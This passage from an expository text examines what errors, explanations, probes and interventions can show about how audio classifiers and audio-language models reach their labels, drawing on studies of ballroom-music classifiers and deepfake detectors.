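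Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested explanations more systematically in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*. They asked Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni to reason step by step before answering, then checked whether the reasoning affected the answer and whether the sound affected the reasoning.

To test whether audio-language models' answers depend on their reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with meaningless text. The answers changed more as the damage increased, but stayed nearly the same when the researchers only rephrased the reasoning. The answers therefore seem to depend on the reasoning's content.

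The link between the sound and the reasoning was weaker. The researchers replaced the recordings with silence, and another language model rated how similar the new reasoning was to the original, from 1 for contradictory to 5 for identical in meaning. Audio Flamingo 3 still scored 3.65 on MMAU and often described sounds that weren't there. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it couldn't hear anything, and scored as low as 2.35 on questions about animals. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the reasoning would be for two unrelated recordings, since the same question will lead to some of the same phrases.

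A model's explanation is therefore not good evidence of the acoustic cue behind its answer, even if it helped produce that answer. But it can suggest what to test. If a model says it heard a sharp voice, an investigator can soften the voice, leave the words unchanged and see whether the answer changes. If the explanation describes a sound nobody else can hear, that suggests the answer came from the text.

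## What an error can establish about a model's reasoning

If a deepfake detector labels several compressed recordings of real people "fake", an investigator might conclude that it treats the effects of compression as a sign of a fake. That inference takes several steps, and any of them can be wrong even if every reference label is right.

### Four types of validity

Validity is the truth of a conclusion that someone draws from evidence. In their 2023 review, Sturm and Flexer distinguish four types, which they take from a textbook on experiments by Shadish and colleagues. Each type applies to a different claim about the detector:

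| Type of validity | Claim | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | The detector makes more errors on compressed recordings | The sample is small and the difference is due to chance |
| Internal | Compression causes the extra errors | The compressed recordings also contain more background noise |
| Construct | The detector treats flat energy as a sign of a fake | The edit that flattened the energy also raised the volume |
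| External | The detector will also reject real phone calls | Phone calls differ from the compressed files in the test |

Sturm and Flexer illustrate the four types with seven simple classifiers that assign one of eight labels to excerpts of ballroom music. They trained the classifiers on 488 excerpts and tested them on 210 others. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 72%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. It is safe to conclude that the classifiers do better than chance, but much harder to tell which method is best. The best classifier from one family had a recall nearly 4 percentage points higher than the best from the other. But *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023), a longer version of the review, repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data, and the first family did better only about three times in five.

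When Sturm and Flexer changed the tempo of the test recordings by up to 15%, the accuracy of all seven classifiers fell to chance. They conclude that the classifiers do not succeed by recognising rhythm. That goes a little too far, because a classifier that recognised each rhythm only at its usual speed would also fail. The test does establish that the classifiers need the tempo to be roughly right.

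Construct validity depends on what the labels stand for. The label "Tango" could refer to a rhythm, a dance or the tempo that competitions require. Suppose a classifier gives the label "Tango" to a cha cha at 130 beats per minute. This is an error if the labels stand for rhythms, but correct if they stand for competition tempos.

Sturm and Flexer tested external validity on 3,484 excerpts that other researchers had downloaded from the same website over a decade later. Accuracy was only slightly lower, between 62% and 68%, so what the classifiers had learned still worked on the newer excerpts. It could still have been a shortcut, because the website sells music for dance competitions and the newer excerpts probably follow similar tempo rules.

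### One error, several explanations

The same evidence often fits several explanations, a problem that philosophers call underdetermination. Sturm shows that a system could label the ballroom recordings using rhythm, tempo or instruments, but also using three simple statistics of how the sound repeats. These statistics have no clear relation to music, yet they gave an accuracy of over 70%. He argues that a high score can have many explanations besides luck and "musical intelligence".

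A single error leaves just as much room. Suppose a classifier labels an engine recording "bird", and the recording contains both wind and a squeak. Either could be the cue. More recordings help only if the two hypotheses predict different labels for them:

| New engine recording | Label if wind is the cue | Label if the squeak is the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and squeak | Bird | Bird |
| Wind only | Bird | Engine |
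| Squeak only | Engine | Bird |
| Neither | Engine | Engine |

If each hypothesis predicts labels with 90% accuracy, one windy recording without a squeak that the classifier labels "bird" multiplies the odds in favour of wind by nine (0.9/0.1), and two such recordings multiply them by 81. Even a hundred errors on recordings with both sounds do not change the odds, because both hypotheses predict the same label for those recordings.

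The investigator also has to predict the model's label before seeing it. Otherwise, if the model labels a recording of an engine in the wind "engine", someone who thinks the model relies on wind noise can keep that hypothesis by deciding afterwards that the wind was too weak. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) treats such questions as formal tests between two hypotheses, for example that a model is sensitive to a suspected spurious feature or that it is insensitive. The investigator then has to decide in advance which result would count against which hypothesis.

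An error may also reflect difficult conditions and reveal little about what the classifier has learned. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a paper on cognition, distinguishes competence from performance. Someone whose view is blocked can't read a page but hasn't lost the ability to read. Similarly, a bird detector that misses a song because a truck is passing may recognise the same song in a quiet wood.

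A shortcut can also produce no errors, which can easily happen by chance when the cue and the label rarely disagree. If wind and label disagree in one clip in 1,000, about 61% of random test sets of 500 clips will contain no such clip (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The absence of suspicious errors is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the right cues, unless the investigator knows that the test set contains clips that could have caused such errors.

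### How common is the property among all recordings?

Suppose 15 of a detector's 20 confident errors are compressed recordings. Whether this is striking depends on how common compression is in the test set. If compression has nothing to do with the errors, each error has the same chance p of being a compressed recording as any other recording does. The chance of finding at least k compressed recordings among n errors is then

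P = Σᵢ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For 15 or more out of 20, the results are:

| Compressed share of the test set | Expected number among 20 errors | Chance of 15 or more | Risk of a confident error, compressed against uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | about 1 in 100 billion | 27 times as high |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 3 times as high |
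| 70% | 14 | 42% | 1.3 times as high |

If 10% of the test set is compressed, chance is very unlikely to explain the number of errors on compressed clips. If 70% is compressed, 15 or more of the errors would fall on compressed clips about four times in ten, even if compression had no effect.

A result like the one in the bottom row doesn't prove that compression is harmless, because 20 errors are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. With 70% of the test set compressed, at least 18 of the 20 errors would have to be on compressed recordings to reach the usual 5% significance level. Even if compression doubled the risk of a confident error, that would happen only about 29% of the time.

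The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If 12 of the 15 compressed recordings come from one speaker, the cue might be something about that speaker's voice. The comparison has to use recordings of the same class as the errors. If all 20 errors are genuine recordings that the detector rejected, p should be the share of genuine recordings that are compressed, which may differ from the share among fakes.

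A study of text shows how easily people skip this comparison. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, the program named the man who arranged the 1996 version. Four of the ten experts in a user study independently suspected that the program was easily distracted by other names, dates or numbers of the right type, and 192 errors fit this description. But the program answered 79% of questions correctly when the passage contained such a distractor, compared with 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item.

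These two figures are less reassuring than they look because the second group includes the first. If nine in ten of these questions had a distractor, accuracy on the rest would have to be about 89% for the overall average to be 80%. Comparing the first group with only the questions that had no distractor would be more informative.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the distractor in each of the 192 errors with a meaningless symbol. The program then gave the right answer in 91 cases, chose the same place in the text in 45, and gave a different wrong answer in 56. So distractors seem to have contributed to about half of these errors, even though the program usually answered correctly despite them. A base rate helps show how much a property raises the risk of an error, but finding the cause of a particular error requires an intervention.

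### Memorable errors

People are more likely to remember that a classifier labelled ABBA's "Mamma Mia" as metal than that it labelled many disco songs as pop. An investigator who starts from the most memorable errors may find an explanation that fits them and few others. Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers that analysed errors by hand. Each paper covered between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

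The categories can be as unreliable as the sample. When participants in the same study tried to find every error that fit a published description of one error type, they selected between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors. People listening to recordings would probably disagree in a similar way about what counts as "background noise". A definition such as "wind audible for at least one second" is easier to apply consistently.

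Looking for an explanation after seeing the errors makes the problem worse, because a recording has countless properties and someone who checks enough of them will find one that seems to go with the errors. If an investigator tests 20 unrelated properties, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Sturm and Flexer list such searches among the threats to statistical conclusions.

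Drawing errors at random, before anyone listens to them, makes it possible to estimate how common a feature is among all the errors. If 30 of 100 randomly drawn errors contain speech, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. This estimate would not be valid for 100 errors that someone picked because they seemed interesting.

To find out whether speech matters, investigators can pair each error with a correctly labelled recording of the same class, length and source. Annotators should hear both kinds in mixed order, without knowing which are errors or what label the classifier gave. They also shouldn't see attribution curves, because a peak can lead them to hear something odd at that point. Annotators in the study of three deepfake detectors did see these curves. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes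 a case in which human bias affected how researchers interpreted a machine's results.

An explanation reached by studying errors still needs to be tested on fresh data. The easiest way to get this data is to set aside half of the errors and their matched correct answers at the start, and listen to them only after studying the other half and writing down a hypothesis.

### Depending on a property, representing it and reasoning with it

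Suppose all these tests support the view that the ballroom network Sturm studied uses tempo as a cue. One could then claim that the network's output depends on tempo, that it represents tempo, or that it reasons with tempo. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

An investigator can show that a classifier depends on a cue by altering the recordings, as Sturm did when he changed their tempo, and doesn't need to look inside the network.

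A network represents tempo only if it has an internal state that carries information about tempo and that the rest of the network uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which information counts as a representation only if the wider system uses it. A network can depend on tempo without having such a state. For example, it might respond separately to repetition at many delays, and its label would change when faster music shortened those delays.

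Researchers often look for information inside a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network may never use it, because it could be left over from earlier processing.

Probes are useful for studying errors in audio-language models because a wrong answer can have several causes. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) lists four: the audio encoder may weaken the information, the projector may discard it, the language model may transform it, or it may survive to the end without affecting the answer.

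Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, found signs of information that survived but didn't help. They joined two clips end to end and asked four models which two genres, sounds or spoken words the clips contained, which came first, and where a given one occurred. They also trained probes to identify each clip's content from the activity at the positions of the question's words. These are the results for genres from GTZAN, with a last column that squares the probe's accuracy to estimate how often it would get both clips right:

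| Model | Accuracy, one clip | Accuracy, two clips | Best probe, per clip | Probe, both clips (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 93.8% | 35.3% | 90.1% | 81% |
| MiMo-Audio | 85.2% | 45.0% | 80.1% | 64% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 87.8% | 40.0% | 67.0% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 96.0% | 82.7% | 79.6% | 63% |

The case is strong for Audio Flamingo Next, which answered 35% of the questions correctly although a probe could identify each genre 90% of the time. It is much weaker for Step-Audio-R1, because many questions require knowing both genres, and the probe would get both right only about 45% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the models chose from a list of options and the probes didn't. Qwen3-Omni did better than its probe, so a probe's accuracy isn't an upper limit on what a model can use. The probes could also have relied on a shortcut, because Zhang and colleagues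 separated the training and test data by track but not by artist.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the internal activity that carries it, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The simplest way is to switch off part of the network, but the result is hard to interpret because a neuron often helps encode several things, and information is often spread over many neurons. According to *AudioSAE* (2026), completely removing information about traits such as accent required suppressing about 2,000 of 6,144 internal features. Switching off a few dozen might have no visible effect even if the model relies on accent.

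Zhang and colleagues blocked the routes that carry information between the sound, the question and the answer. Blocking the direct route from sound to answer harmed transcription most, while answers to questions suffered more when they blocked the route through the question's words. But they mostly had to use examples that the models got right, because further damage to a wrong answer is hard to interpret. The experiment therefore can't show where the models fail on the two-clip questions.

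Reasoning requires a system to combine several pieces of information to reach a conclusion, so representing one property is not enough. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ordinary probing reveals concepts, such as "cat", but not whole statements, such as "the cat sat on the mat". To show that the ballroom network reasons with tempo, researchers would have to find separate internal states for tempo and another property, such as metre. Changing either state should then change the label as a particular rule predicts, even for combinations of tempo and metre that never occurred in training.

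Interchange interventions can provide evidence that a network follows a proposed rule. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes as the rule predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used these interventions on a language task to find out how networks compose their internal representations. Probes can't show this because they measure only correlation.

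Errors can suggest what rule to test. If the ballroom network first estimates tempo and sometimes doubles it by mistake, it should label some sambas at 102 beats per minute "Quickstep", since quicksteps have about 204. But a network that only matches patterns of repetition could easily make the same error, because music at those two tempos repeats at many of the same delays. Only evidence from inside the network could distinguish the two explanations.

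### Is "reasoning" a useful word for classifiers?

Kelly and Chockler write that their search for important frequencies helps to understand the "reasoning process" of audio classifiers. Their experiments provide evidence that the classifiers' labels depend on those frequencies, so "reasoning" here seems to mean any process that leads from a recording to a label. That use of the word is harmless, but readers may easily take it to mean more.

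Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a more demanding use of a related word, "understanding". On his account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising examples, if that model is stably linked to the world, and if the system itself can use the model to make predictions. A probe that a researcher adds later doesn't count as part of the system's ability. A shortcut doesn't count as understanding, because it summarises accidents of the training data.

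Freeborn argues that neural networks often have "fractured" understanding, which is reliable in some areas and missing in others. In his view understanding comes in degrees, so a strange error doesn't prove that a system understands nothing. One of his tests is whether predictions stay the same when irrelevant features change, and he accepts that people's interests determine what counts as irrelevant. The ballroom network fails this test if its task is to recognise rhythm, because small changes of tempo are then irrelevant, but the test is unfair if the task is to choose music for competitions, where tempo is relevant.

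Sturm is more sceptical. He compares people who credit his ballroom network with knowledge of rhythm to someone who hears a stereo playing and concludes it must be a capable musician. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, see much to gain from bringing psychology and AI research together, but call for careful and consistent language when comparing artificial and biological intelligence.

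The disagreement matters most when the stronger word leads people to expect different behaviour. If a bank's staff hear that a detector "reasoned" that a caller's voice was fake because its energy was flat, they may expect the detector to change its verdict if told that the caller was using a bad phone line. A detector that takes only the recording as input can't do this. An audio-language model also takes text, so researchers could include that fact in the question and test whether the model changes its answer for compressed recordings of real people while still rejecting compressed fakes.
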